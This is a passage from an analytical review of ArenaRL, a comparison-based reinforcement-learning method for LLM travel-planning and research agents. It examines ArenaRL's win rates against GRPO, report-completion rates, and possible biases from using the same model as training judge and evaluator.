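| Comparing ways to travel | 14.1 | 14.3 | 22.9 | 31.7 |
| One-day trip | 20.4 | 21.9 | 34.9 | 58.0 |
| Trip of several days | 7.1 | 8.6 | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| Mean | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.5 | 41.8 |

GRPO with absolute scores left the mean win rate unchanged, while ArenaRL raised it to 41.8%. ArenaRL also improved results on multi-day trips, which Zhang and colleagues had left out of the fine-tuning data. Increasing the group size from 8 to 16 helped on every kind of request except those for nearby places, with the biggest gain on one-day trips. Zhang and colleagues think larger groups are more likely to contain an unusually good plan for the policy to learn from.

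A separate test applied ArenaRL to Qwen3-8B without the initial fine-tuning. The model's win rate on tasks about nearby places rose from 0% to 71% in 160 steps. Comparisons can therefore provide a useful signal even when the first plans are very poor, although absolute scores might also have distinguished between such plans.

### ArenaRL's research agents

The gap is even larger for the research agents, where ArenaRL has a win rate of 64.3% and GRPO has 25.2%. But these figures count only the prompts for which a model produced a report. Many attempts filled the model's context window before the agent wrote its answer.

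| | Fine-tuned only | GRPO | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a finished report | 32% | 17% | 99% |
| Win rate among finished reports | 16.7% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Approximate win rate if unfinished reports lose | 5% | 4% | 64% |

GRPO's win rate is based on only 17 reports from 100 test prompts, so its margin of error is about 20 points. The clearest difference between the models is that ArenaRL's agent nearly always finished.

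Zhang and colleagues argue that absolute scores miss small improvements in long tasks, but the difference between delivering a report and failing to deliver one is large. If each attempt has a 32% chance of finishing, about 95% of groups of eight contain at least one finished report. A program could have given unfinished attempts a low score without a judge, and this would have given the policy a clear signal. But the GRPO agent finished less often after training than before, so its reward may have handled unfinished attempts badly. Yang and colleagues' GDPO results show that absolute scores can train a research agent successfully.

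As in the writing tests, only ArenaRL's judge read more than the final answers. This matters more for agents because the final evaluation also graded reasoning and tool use, so GRPO received no direct feedback on part of what the test measured. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the research agents, because ArenaRL led by 42 points on both the research plan and the use of tools, and by an average of 38 points on the other five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. Measuring how much it explains would require giving an absolute-score judge the same records that ArenaRL's judge read.

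Another weakness is that Qwen3-Max, the judge in ArenaRL's training, was also one of the two models that graded the tests. The published win rates average its results with those from Claude 4 Sonnet. If Claude's results had shown no difference between ArenaRL and GRPO, Qwen3-Max's would have had to show a gap of 51 points on travel and 78 on research to produce the published averages. Claude's results therefore very probably favored ArenaRL too, though perhaps by less than the average.

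People and the model judges agreed on 73.9% of verdicts and disagreed on about a quarter. Random errors in the disputed verdicts would mostly pull both win rates toward 50% and make the gap look smaller, while errors that favor one model's style could make it look larger. We can't tell from the overall agreement rate which kind of error is present.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ArenaRL on data from Amap, the Chinese map service that helped develop it. On open-ended travel requests, such as finding a quiet bar with a river view for a date, the service's main business metric rose from 69% to 80%. The researchers don't define the metric or report a result for a model trained on absolute scores.
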